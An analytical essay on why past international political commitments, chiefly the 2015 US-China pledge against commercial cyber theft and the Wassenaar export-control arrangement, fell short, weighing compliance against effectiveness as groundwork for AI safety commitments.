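# Why past cyber and technology pledges fell short, and what their record implies for AI safety commitments

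## What kinds of promises these are, and how to tell whether one worked

Governments regularly promise each other restraint through *political commitments*, which are not binding in international law. They may issue a statement at a summit, agree on a list of goods they will not sell freely, or promise to fill in a form each year about their laboratories. Governments have made such commitments about cyber espionage, exports of sensitive technology and biological research, mostly without inspectors or penalties. Between 2024 and 2026 the United States and China added several about artificial intelligence. Anyone drafting the next AI clause would want to know whether the older commitments changed what governments did, and which design features helped. Most of the evidence comes from three of those older commitments.

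### Three promises

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. This 2015 pledge is the only bilateral promise of the three. It did not cover spying for national security. Both governments published the wording, in The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Analysts still dispute whether China kept the promise.

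The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including Russia but not China. It began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western states had limited exports to the Soviet bloc. Members promise to control exports of the arms and "dual-use" goods (civilian products with military uses) on agreed *control lists*, and to report certain sales and refusals to each other. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, each member alone decides whether to approve or refuse a sale.

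The last promise accompanies the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a near-universal treaty in force since 1975. The treaty has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Its ban on biological weapons is binding law, but the promise considered here is a smaller undertaking. Since 1986, members have agreed to tell each other every year about their laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. Diplomats call these declarations *confidence-building measures*, or CBMs. They are meant to reduce suspicion, but they come with no proof that the information is complete.

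### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and the injured party gains legal remedies, such as a claim for redress. When a state breaks a political commitment, the injured party has no such claim, but it can complain, retaliate lawfully, or trust the other side less next time. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that non-binding instruments create no new legal obligations but may carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance". Congress evidently expects some of them to matter, since US law now requires the executive branch to submit the important ones to it. The test of importance includes whether a text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on foreign policy, according to the Service's *International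 Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*.

Whether a document is legally binding depends on the intent behind it, much more than on its title. Calling it a memorandum of understanding does not by itself make it non-binding. Drafters usually show their intent through their choice of verbs. Treaties typically use "shall", while political texts use "should" or "intends to".

The phrase "politically binding" makes this less clear because it has no settled meaning. In 1986, BWC members used it to describe their declarations, and the World Trade Organization uses it to describe Wassenaar decisions. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, reports that BWC members still disagree about whether the phrase obliges them to file the yearly forms or merely encourages them to.

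Legal force is easy to overrate. The BWC is a treaty, yet it has no formal arrangements for verification. Negotiators tried through the 1990s to add a legally binding protocol, but CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the effort halted in 2001. Legal form also cannot explain why one of the three promises did better than another, because all three are political commitments.

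### Compliance, effectiveness and participation

People who say an agreement "worked" can mean at least three things. *Compliance* is behaviour that matches what the text requires. *Effectiveness* is how much the commitment changes behaviour compared with what would have happened without it. *Participation* is the share of members that carry out some procedure, such as filing a yearly form.

A pledge can achieve perfect compliance without being effective. Suppose two countries each exported 140 sensitive machines the year before last and 100 last year. Demand is falling, and each will sell 60 this year with or without a pledge. If they pledge to export no more than 70 each, both will comply, but the pledge will not have reduced exports. An official who compares this year with last year will wrongly credit the pledge with a cut of 40 machines per country.

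Now lower the ceiling to 20. Both countries make an effort, fall short and sell 30.

| Ceiling in the pledge | Sales without the pledge | Actual sales | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 each | 60 each | 60 each | Both comply | None |
| 20 each | 60 each | 30 each | Neither complies | 30 fewer each |

Anyone who judged by compliance alone would prefer the useless pledge to the one that halved the trade.

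Nobody can observe the second column, which shows what would have happened without the pledge. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggest two rough substitutes, the situation at signing or a projection of the trend from the years before. In the example, the first substitute gives 100 machines, and using it would credit the pledge with a reduction of 40 that would have happened anyway. The second continues the fall of 40 a year and gives 60, which is correct only because the invented trend continued. Real trends change, and with cyber theft even the starting figure is uncertain, because victims do not notice every intrusion.

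Participation is the easiest of the three to count and the least informative. Shearer and colleagues counted 104 declarations by BWC members in 2023, a little over half the membership. A government can file every year but leave out a laboratory, while another with nothing to hide may not file because it has only a few arms control officials. The filing rate therefore cannot show who is keeping the ban on biological weapons or whether the forms have improved compliance.

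### The selection problem

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and Oran Young found that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any enforcement. When a state lapses, they argued, the cause is usually a vague text, weak administration, or social and economic change beyond the state's control. They therefore favored consultation, technical help and more transparency over punishment, which they considered costly and likely to sour relations.

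Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept the compliance record but reject the lesson drawn from it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

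States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states keep whatever they sign, or that they sign only what they already intended to do, and an observer cannot tell which from the rate alone. Downs and his co-authors therefore measure the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 70-machine pledge above has no depth, while the 20-machine pledge has a depth of 40 machines per country, of which it achieved 30.

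Depth matters because deeper promises are more tempting to break. In one model, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 percent if they had no agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma. The only penalty for cheating is that the victim puts its own tariff back up for a while. A cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, and beyond a cut of about 37 percent even permanent punishment is not enough. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate, but deeper promises need stronger enforcement in any dilemma of this kind.

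Their historical evidence points the same way, though less firmly. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States had none under construction. Its successor left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them, was ratified. (That last judgement leans on studies from 1994, early in the protocol's life.)

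Two arms treaties are awkward for the theory. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapon, and the START agreement cut strategic warheads by 40 percent, both without provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but add that these came as the Soviet system was falling apart, so the natural baseline for judging them is the conduct of a state that no longer existed. This reply is persuasive for START. But the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so in that case the reply looks more like a way to protect the theory.

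Compliance alone doesn't show how much a promise achieved, because the parties may have kept it only by promising little. A promise they broke may still have asked for more, and achieved more, than promises that other governments kept. Researchers study the 2015 pledge, Wassenaar and the BWC declarations partly because these have a reputation for disappointing people, so the three cases cannot show how often political commitments fail. They can help explain why commitments fail if they are compared with agreements that held.

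### Six features of design, and a rival explanation

Six features of an agreement lie, at least partly, in the hands of the people who draft it.

*Specificity* is the degree to which two readers of a pledge can agree on whether a given act breaks it. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' fleets between the world wars, had both precise and vague terms. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and Downs and colleagues could compare that limit with two American carriers that came out closer to 36,000. It also restricted Japanese fortifications in the Pacific islands without defining "fortification" or "naval base", which left room to argue about what Japan had built there. The 2015 pledge depends on the *intent* to give companies an advantage, which is harder to establish than a ship's tonnage.

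*Monitoring* here means any way that one party, or a third party, can learn whether another party is complying. It includes satellites, spies, private security firms and customs records as well as inspectors, so an agreement with no inspection clause may still have plenty of monitoring. In cyberspace, monitoring also requires *attribution*, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf. A yearly declaration is a weak form of monitoring because the party being monitored supplies the evidence.

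Under *reciprocity*, each side gives up something comparable and can withdraw it if the other defects. Tariff cuts are a natural example. The 2015 pledge is reciprocal on paper, since the same words bind both governments. But Obama said when announcing it that the United States "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain" (Obama administration 2015). If so, Washington gave up nothing by signing and had nothing to withdraw. Retaliation is also easier to target between two parties than among many. A state that stops filing its BWC form to protest one offender deprives every other member of the information too. Downs and his co-authors suggest a different reason why many deep agreements have few members: a group that admits only states with little need to defect can set a stricter standard and enforce it. They say they do not know whether states have to choose between depth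 and wide membership.

A *response to breach* is what an agreement provides for when a party breaks it, from a consultation to a penalty. It deters only if the offender loses at least as much from it as they gain from the breach. The rules on oil pollution from tankers show the difference this can make. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also much easier to check, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from the penalty. A study of the case argues that the penalty and the easier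 checking were both necessary.

A *rule for updating the text* sets how the parties change it when technology or circumstances change. Both Wassenaar and the BWC working group now considering reforms use a *consensus rule*, under which any member can block a change. The world trade system reversed its consensus rule for dispute rulings in the 1990s, so that a ruling, which either party to the dispute could previously block, now takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it.

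*Domestic implementation* covers the laws, agencies and budgets through which a government carries out its promise at home. Wassenaar depends on it entirely, because the control lists have no force until each member writes them into its own export law, and practice varies from country to country. For the 2015 pledge, it depended on whether the leaders who made the pledge could make their own services keep it. Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, mention that some observers at the time worried the pledge might not reflect the intentions of China's army.

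A different kind of explanation is *outside pressure*, meaning a penalty, such as sanctions or indictments, that one party threatens separately from the text of the pledge. The United States put considerable pressure on China before the 2015 pledge. US prosecutors indicted five Chinese military hackers in May 2014. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people responsible for such theft, and nine days before the pledge was announced he warned that the government was ready to take "countervailing actions". If Chinese commercial hacking then fell, fear of sanctions alone could explain the fall, regardless of the pledge's wording.

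Downs and his co-authors would count such threats as enforcement, which makes sense for their purposes because a penalty deters in the same way wherever it comes from. The distinction matters more to someone drafting a clause, who can include a hotline or a definition but not the other side's fear of the US Treasury. Threats made outside an agreement can also lead to penalties within one. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the trade system that preceded the WTO, independently of that system's decisions, and some scholars credit this pressure with the stronger penalties in the WTO's later rules.

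Two kinds of evidence help to show whether a pledge's design or the pressure on its signatories changed their behaviour. One is how signatories behaved when the same wording was agreed under a weaker threat. The other is when the behaviour changed. If the change began before the signing, the text can explain little of it, unless a government started early because it expected to sign.

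## The 2015 US-China pledge on commercial cyber theft

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published a report on a group of hackers it called APT1. Mandiant traced the group to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai, and accused it of stealing data from at least 141 organizations. US officials had complained about Chinese theft of trade secrets for years. They could seldom show their evidence without revealing how they had obtained it, whereas Mandiant, as a private company, was free to publish its findings.

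China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, and Washington soon lost the initiative. Obama prepared to raise the theft with Xi at a summit in June 2013, just as Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, exposed how much the United States spied on others. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the leaks drew attention away from China and weakened whatever leverage Obama had. (FireEye, another security company, had bought Mandiant by the time it wrote this, so it has a stake in the story of what the 2013 report achieved.)

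The US government regarded spying for national security as normal but spying to benefit particular companies as theft, a distinction few other governments made. US prosecutors applied it in May 2014, when they indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking into companies such as Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. These were the first such US charges against a foreign government's personnel, and many in Washington doubted that they would have any effect. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, wondered whether the indictment was just "a very sophisticated form of legal PR".

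Sanctions were a more practical threat. Obama's April 2015 order allowed sanctions on anyone "complicit" in stealing trade secrets by hacking, not only the hackers. In late August the press reported that his administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and individuals. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party security official, to Washington to negotiate. Chinese police reportedly arrested a handful of hackers at American request, and three days before the announcement Xi said in Seattle that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", according to Rollins and colleagues.

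China therefore had a reason to make the promise even if it did not plan to change its behavior, because a promise might delay the sanctions until after the state visit. Obama did not withdraw the threat. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he told reporters (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). He added that he could still use sanctions against hackers for what they had already done.

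### What the text forbids

Nearly every phrase in the pledge's central sentence narrows the promise. Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the "cyber-enabled theft" of trade secrets and other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies or industries.

The pledge binds only governments. Chinese hackers included army units, contractors, patriotic volunteers and ordinary criminals, and FireEye often could not tell which of them the state directed. Even an army unit may not be acting for the government. The 2014 indictment alleges that a state-owned company hired Unit 61398 to build a "secret" database of corporate intelligence. If the officers did this work as a sideline, without Beijing's approval, lawyers could argue at length about whether the Chinese government had "conducted" it.

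"Knowingly support" covers a government that helps other people steal, but not clearly one that ignores the theft, and any government can say it did not know. A separate promise partly closes this gap. Each side agreed to cooperate, within its own laws, with requests to investigate cybercrime and to stop malicious activity coming from its territory. Once Washington had sent Beijing the details of a theft, Beijing could no longer claim not to know about it. Obama described much the same agreement to reporters. He accepted Xi's point that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, but he expected both governments to act against private hackers once they learned of them.

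The commitment on "cyber-enabled" theft does not cover an engineer who walks off with blueprints on a memory stick. A second clause, among the economic items in the list China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, omits that word and covers misappropriation by any method, but in it the two sides only affirm what states "should not" do.

The pledge is narrow mainly because it covers only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Hackers who copy the plans of a fighter jet for the Chinese air force do not break it, even if they take them from a private company. The theft of some 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which Americans discovered a few months before the summit, would not have broken it either. Nor does spying on another government's position in trade talks, as long as the government doing the spying does not pass what it learns to companies.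 The pledge does forbid stealing a solar company's price list to give to a Chinese competitor.

Much of what China wants lies between these cases. FireEye gives the example of navigation technology, which could be equally useful to an army or a company, and admits that it can't classify such a theft without seeing who ends up using the data. An investigator inside the victim's network can see files leave, but not whether they go to a naval laboratory, a drone manufacturer, or first one and then the other. The pledge also defines a violation by the purpose at the time of the theft, so even a Chinese product that plainly copies an American one is only indirect evidence. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, suggests that Chinese leaders may sincerely count the theft of dual-use technology as national security, and adds that the Trump administration made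 this easier by describing economic security as national security too.

Xi's wording at the press conference was broader. He said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and he did not mention intent. An American official could quote that sentence against him, but the published text is what both governments negotiated.

The pledge does not mention sabotage or preparations for it. The United States has since accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of power and water utilities (the Volt Typhoon campaign) and of breaking into telephone companies to spy on calls (Salt Typhoon). These may be the most dangerous Chinese operations of the past decade, but neither is a theft of trade secrets for companies, so neither is evidence of whether China kept the pledge.

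### The machinery around the promise

The governments also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help. It was to meet by the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. The White House listed the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, among the Chinese participants. The army was not listed, although five of its officers were under indictment for commercial cyber theft. A group of senior experts was to discuss rules of state behaviour in cyberspace.

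Officials were to use the hotline only to escalate problems that came up while they were handling requests for help. A commentary quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) noted that the hotline seemed limited to cybercrime and excluded national security. The commentary also doubted its worth because the Chinese side had sometimes failed to answer an older military line.

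For about a year, the arrangements for carrying out the pledge worked more or less as designed. The ministers' dialogue met in December 2015 and June 2016, agreed on guidelines for requesting help, and ran exercises. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, China's Ministry of Public Security reported in August 2016 that the hotline was running. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the American delegation to Beijing that June, said her side brought up the pledge in every conversation and told the Chinese there was "not a lot of public confidence" in it.

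The dialogue met for a third time in December 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017, reaffirmed the 2015 commitments, and then lapsed. Neither government has disclosed whether anyone used the hotline to complain about stolen trade secrets.

The ministers reviewed answers to requests for help, but their meetings did little to determine whether a party had broken the pledge. A government could reply promptly to every request about credit card fraud while its intelligence service kept stealing. The text set no standard of proof and named no consequence for a breach. Each government had to judge the other from its own evidence.

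### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on what happened next comes from a company's customer records. FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Between February 2013 and May 2016 it found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were spread over 25 other countries and territories. (One victim was a privately held Chinese conglomerate.)

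FireEye's monthly count of active compromises began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The steepest drop came just before Xi's visit, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The well-known figure of a 90 percent fall, which appears in the same article, covers the two years to June 2016, most of which came before the signing.

FireEye published a chart without the monthly numbers, and others have estimated them from the chart by eye. Chua (2017) did this most thoroughly in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis.

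| Month | Active compromises, roughly | Read by | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Segal | Mandiant names Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | MIT Technology Review | The peak |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua | Seven months after the indictment |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua | Press reports of coming sanctions |
| September 2015 | 10 | Chua | The pledge |
| May 2016 | 3 | Chua | Last month on the chart |

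On these readings, the number of compromises fell by 67 between the peak and the last month, and about 60 of that drop had occurred by the month of the pledge. FireEye concluded that the pledge was "one point amongst dramatic changes" already under way, and credited Xi's military and political reforms, public exposure of the hacking, and American pressure.

Hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three of them broke into four firms connected with making semiconductors. Others installed backdoors at an American healthcare organization and collected passwords at a European logistics company. In several of these cases, FireEye saw no data leave. In others, the intruders had packed files for removal, including navigation software at an American technology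 company and documents about US military projects at a European consultancy. None of these cases proves a breach, since nobody outside China knows who was meant to have the files, but they suggest that Chinese hackers were still interested in Western companies.

### What a vendor's records can show

A real fall in detected intrusions seems well established. FireEye had no obvious commercial reason to invent one. In August 2016 it announced layoffs of about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the fall in Chinese activity. US intelligence chiefs, who had other sources, also reported less hacking from China.

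But FireEye's chart does not measure compliance with the pledge. It counts network intrusions, whether or not anything was stolen. It includes intrusions into public bodies as well as companies, and by groups that spied for the army as well as any that spied for business. If China had stopped all its commercial theft but doubled its military spying, the count could still have risen.

The chart counts break-ins under way each month, so one that lasts a year appears twelve times. Several people have misread it as a count of attacks per month, but on that reading the six months in the table alone would account for more than 190 of the study's 262 compromises. Because the chart includes ongoing break-ins, new ones may have begun to fall well before mid-2014, with the total falling only later as intruders left or victims removed them. Or Chinese hackers may have kept trying as hard as before,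 while American companies, alarmed by the Mandiant report, got better at removing them.

FireEye drew its data from investigations for clients and from equipment installed in their networks, and it said that its view of different regions depended on where its customers were. It did not publish monthly customer numbers, so no one can calculate a rate of compromises per customer. The data would not include an intrusion at a small manufacturer that had never hired a security firm.

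The data for the last months are the least reliable, because victims often take a long time to notice an intruder. Mandiant put the median at 146 days for the cases it investigated in 2015, and FireEye's report describes a group that first entered an American software company in December 2012 and came back in 2014 and again in 2016. A March 2016 break-in that the victim discovered that autumn could not be in a report published in June. Some of the apparent decline after the pledge must therefore be hacking that nobody had found yet. This problem affects the earlier decline much less, because investigators had had a year or two to find those break-ins.

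### Did the pledge speed up the fall?

Chua agrees that the decline began before the pledge but argues that the pledge accelerated it. Active compromises fell 57 percent between December 2014 and August 2015, from 35 to 15. They fell 70 percent over the eight months after the signing, from 10 to 3. The monthly numbers also became steadier, which Chua takes as a sign that China had settled into a new policy rather than reacting temporarily.

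Chua reasonably asks whether the decline changed after the pledge, and he rightly complains that nearly every commentator cited FireEye without analysing its numbers. But his answer depends on very few compromises. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, the 10 compromises active in September 2015 would have fallen to about 4 by May 2016, and the chart shows 3. The acceleration therefore amounts to a single compromise among FireEye's customers, read by eye from a chart whose final months are certainly too low. If the true figure for May was 5, the decline slowed after the pledge. The steadiness of the later figures also means little, because a number that stays between 3 and 10 cannot swing as widely as one that starts at 70.

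Chua looked for confirmation in Hackmageddon, a blog that logs publicly reported cyberattacks around the world. Its totals changed little over the period, but they combine attackers from every country, so they reveal little about China's attacks in particular. He also gives China credit for arrests, continued meetings and a new cybersecurity law. These show that the government was putting effort into the relationship, but not what its intelligence services were doing.

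The decline in Chinese hacking started in 2014, so the expectation of signing a pledge in 2015 cannot explain how it began. The pledge may still explain the steep drop before the September 2015 visit, if Beijing told its hackers to hold back that summer because an agreement was already in prospect. FireEye suggests instead that China wanted to avoid embarrassing news during the visit.

### The American case that China broke it

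In June 2016 a senior Obama administration official said only that the administration was "still doing an assessment". In March 2018 the Trump administration's US Trade Representative reported on an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign practices it finds unreasonable. The investigation's fourth main finding was that China "conducts and supports" theft from the computer networks of US companies. President Trump's memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) repeated the finding and ordered tariffs in response to the investigation as a whole.

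The wording is close to the pledge's but not the same. According to the memorandum, the stolen information included technical data and negotiating positions, and it served China's scientific progress, military modernization and economic development. The pledge permits some of those purposes. The test under Section 301 is whether a practice is unreasonable and burdens American commerce, which is easier to prove than that a government stole in order to help companies.

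In November 2018 the US Trade Representative said that the hacking was intensifying and becoming more sophisticated. IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, when asked about this, told American officials to read a Chinese government paper on how firmly China protected intellectual property, without answering the charge.

Criminal cases give more detail. In October 2018, US prosecutors charged intelligence officers from Jiangsu province and hackers working for them with a long campaign to steal the design of a jet engine, while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. The campaign closely matches what the pledge forbids, but the hacking described in the indictment ended in May 2015, four months before the pledge. In 2017, prosecutors charged three men at a security company in Guangzhou with hacking Siemens,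 Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. That hacking continued into 2017, but the indictment contained no allegation that the Chinese government was involved.

In December 2018, US prosecutors accused two members of a hacking group known as APT10 of working with the Tianjin branch of China's Ministry of State Security until that year. From about 2014, the group had been breaking into companies that run other firms' computer systems to reach those firms' data. Its victims included more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 pledge, and Britain said it also violated the British agreement with China. The Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of fabricating facts and denied that China had ever taken part in stealing commercial secrets.

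In this case, the state link and the dates both fit, but it is less clear that the hackers intended to benefit Chinese companies. Prosecutors charged them with identity theft, conspiracy to hack and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, none of which required proof that a Chinese company gained anything. The same hackers also took personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy, which is ordinary espionage. A skeptic could argue that the group was gathering whatever it could for the state.

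That argument became harder to make in July 2021, when prosecutors charged three officers of the Ministry of State Security's Hainan branch, and a hacker who worked with them, over a campaign that lasted until 2018. This time the charges included economic espionage. According to the Justice Department, the group wanted chemical formulas, technology for servicing commercial aircraft, and information that would help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad, such as railway contracts. Spying for that last purpose is hard to describe as national security. If the allegations are true, part of the Chinese government broke the pledge within three years of China making it.

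They remain allegations, since the defendants stayed beyond the reach of US courts and no court has tested the evidence. In May 2024 the US Trade Representative concluded that China had persisted with the practices that had prompted the tariffs, including theft by hacking. In March 2025 US intelligence agencies still accused China of stealing intellectual property from companies on three continents. Beijing continues to deny all of it.

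Violations of the pledge are hard to prove in public because it is hard to establish who carried out an attack. FireEye says that its investigators never find "a smoking gun". They build a case from the tools and servers that hackers reuse, the language settings in their software, the hours they work and the victims they choose. A careful intruder can fake some of these clues. A government may also have intercepted messages or an informer, but it may lose the source if it publishes that evidence. So the accuser withholds its best proof, the accused calls the charge groundless, and other countries mostly believe whichever side they already trusted. Even perfect attribution would not establish who was meant to profit from the theft.

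### Why the hacking fell, and why it came back

The timing of the fall fits American pressure fairly well. The count turned down around the time of the May 2014 indictment and dropped most steeply as the threat of sanctions became public. Exposure alone seems to have done less, because the count rose for seven months after Mandiant named Unit 61398. One group in FireEye's study stopped attacking organizations in the United States but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, as one would expect if it feared Washington in particular. Still, two matches in timing are weak evidence, especially since the chart doesn't show when new break-ins fell.

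James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA [the Chinese army] and reduce corruption." Since 2012, Xi had been cracking down on officers who used state resources for private business, such as selling stolen secrets to companies. On this view, Xi gave up a practice that had enriched individual units more than it had helped China. This explanation is consistent with a decline that began in 2014, but the reorganization that put the army's hackers under a new central command came on the last day of 2015, too late to explain most of the decline.

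Pressure and reform could easily have worked together. The indictment showed Xi, or reminded him, what some of his officers were doing, and the sanctions made their side work harmful to everyone else.

Other observers doubted that theft had fallen as much as the number of detected intrusions. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thought that China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage, in which hackers take everything and sort it later, to fewer, chosen targets. The APT10 case supports this. The group was already breaking into computer service companies while FireEye's count fell to single digits. One such break-in could give access to many customers' networks, so a count of compromises would miss most of the damage.

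The work also seems to have passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose provincial branches appear in the main indictments of 2018 and 2021. That would explain why hacking first fell and later returned in a quieter form. But the ministry's Jiangsu officers had allegedly been targeting the jet engine since 2010, five years before the pledge. Some of the apparent shift may just reflect which hackers American investigators had identified by then.

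The trade war did not start the theft. The campaigns of APT10 and the Hainan group had been under way for years when the first tariffs that Washington imposed partly because of hacking took effect in July 2018. The tariffs may have removed a reason to stop, since Beijing then had less to lose by continuing. Burke mentions another possible explanation for the end of China's restraint, that Xi saw the pledge as a personal understanding with Obama that expired when Obama left office. The dates fit this explanation a little better, though no public evidence shows that Xi thought so.

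### The same promise to other governments

China soon made nearly the same promise to other governments, which had not threatened it with sanctions over hacking. It reached agreements with Britain in October 2015, Germany in 2016 and Australia in April 2017. In November 2015 the leaders of the G20 group of major economies affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. Their statement kept the US-China pledge's words about intent but dropped "knowingly", which made it slightly stricter on paper, and used "should", which made it weaker.

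*Hacking for Cash* (2018), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, concluded that China was clearly or probably in breach of its agreements with the United States, Germany and Australia. This suggests that the wording alone did not restrain China, since hacking should then have fallen in each country after it signed. The report too found that Chinese hackers had become more selective and more skilful.

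This counts against the idea that the text was enough. It is weaker evidence that American pressure made the difference, because the institute found China in breach of its pledge to the United States as well. A proper test would compare the number of intrusions before and after each signing, and the 80 compromises FireEye recorded outside the United States, spread over 25 places and more than three years, are far too few for that. Chinese hackers also remained active elsewhere. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, although much of that may have been military spying that no pledge forbade.

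Germany's experience suggests an explanation unrelated to pledges or threats. Hans-Georg Maaßen, then head of the country's domestic intelligence service, said in 2018 that Chinese industrial espionage by hacking had dropped sharply there, probably because Chinese takeovers of German companies had increased. A company that buys a competitor gets its technology without having to steal it. If Maaßen was right, hacking should have picked up again once Germany and the United States tightened their rules on foreign takeovers in 2017 and 2018, whatever China had promised.

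## The Wassenaar Arrangement: export controls by consensus

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement control exports using lists, which avoids disputes like the one over China's 2015 pledge, where a breach depends on the intended use of stolen files. Their dual-use list describes goods by technical thresholds, so a company that sells lasers can look up the power at which a laser needs an export licence. The EU's version, which also draws on separate groups for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods, has more than 1,800 items, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Lists this exact go out of date, and since 2022 the members have struggled to add the technologies that most of them worry about, mainly because Russia can veto every addition.

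### How an item gets onto the list

Suppose the Dutch government wants members to control a new machine for making computer chips. Its officials draft an entry that describes the machine and sets a threshold, such as the finest pattern it can print. Specialists from the member governments then argue over the wording, since the threshold has to catch the sensitive machines without burdening firms that sell ordinary equipment. If they agree on a text, it goes to the plenary, a meeting of all the members usually held in Vienna each December.

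All 42 member governments have to agree before a new technology is added to the Wassenaar control list. The proceedings are confidential, so a government can object without having to defend its objection in public. Adding a technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The entry then has to become law in each country. For EU members, the European Commission adds it to a common list that binds all 27 states, after giving the European Parliament and the national governments two months to object. The changes that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2025 took effect in the EU on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's exporter guide *Check your material master* (2026). Britain's version was due on 1 December, according to the government notice reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice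 to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). The changes therefore took almost a year to reach exporters after all 42 governments had agreed to them.

A company that wants to export a controlled item applies for a licence, and its own government decides. Two members can give opposite answers about the same buyer without either breaking the arrangement. A member may approve a sale that another has just refused, and for sensitive dual-use goods it only has to tell the others afterwards.

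### The veto that CoCom had

CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, lasted until 1994 and was also a political commitment. A member that wanted to sell the Soviets an item from the strictest part of the list needed the consent of all the others, so Washington could stop a French or Japanese sale by refusing. Wassenaar's founders gave up that power. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* explains that the new arrangement was not meant to target any particular state. Russia was also joining, and few Western governments would have wanted it to rule on their companies' exports.

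Both bodies worked by consensus, but with opposite results. When CoCom's members disagreed about a sale, the sale did not go ahead. When Wassenaar's members disagree about a new item, it stays off the list, and companies can keep selling it unless their own government steps in. A single stubborn member could therefore make CoCom stricter, whereas in Wassenaar it makes the controls looser. (CoCom's members needed unanimity to change their lists too, but they had a common enemy.)

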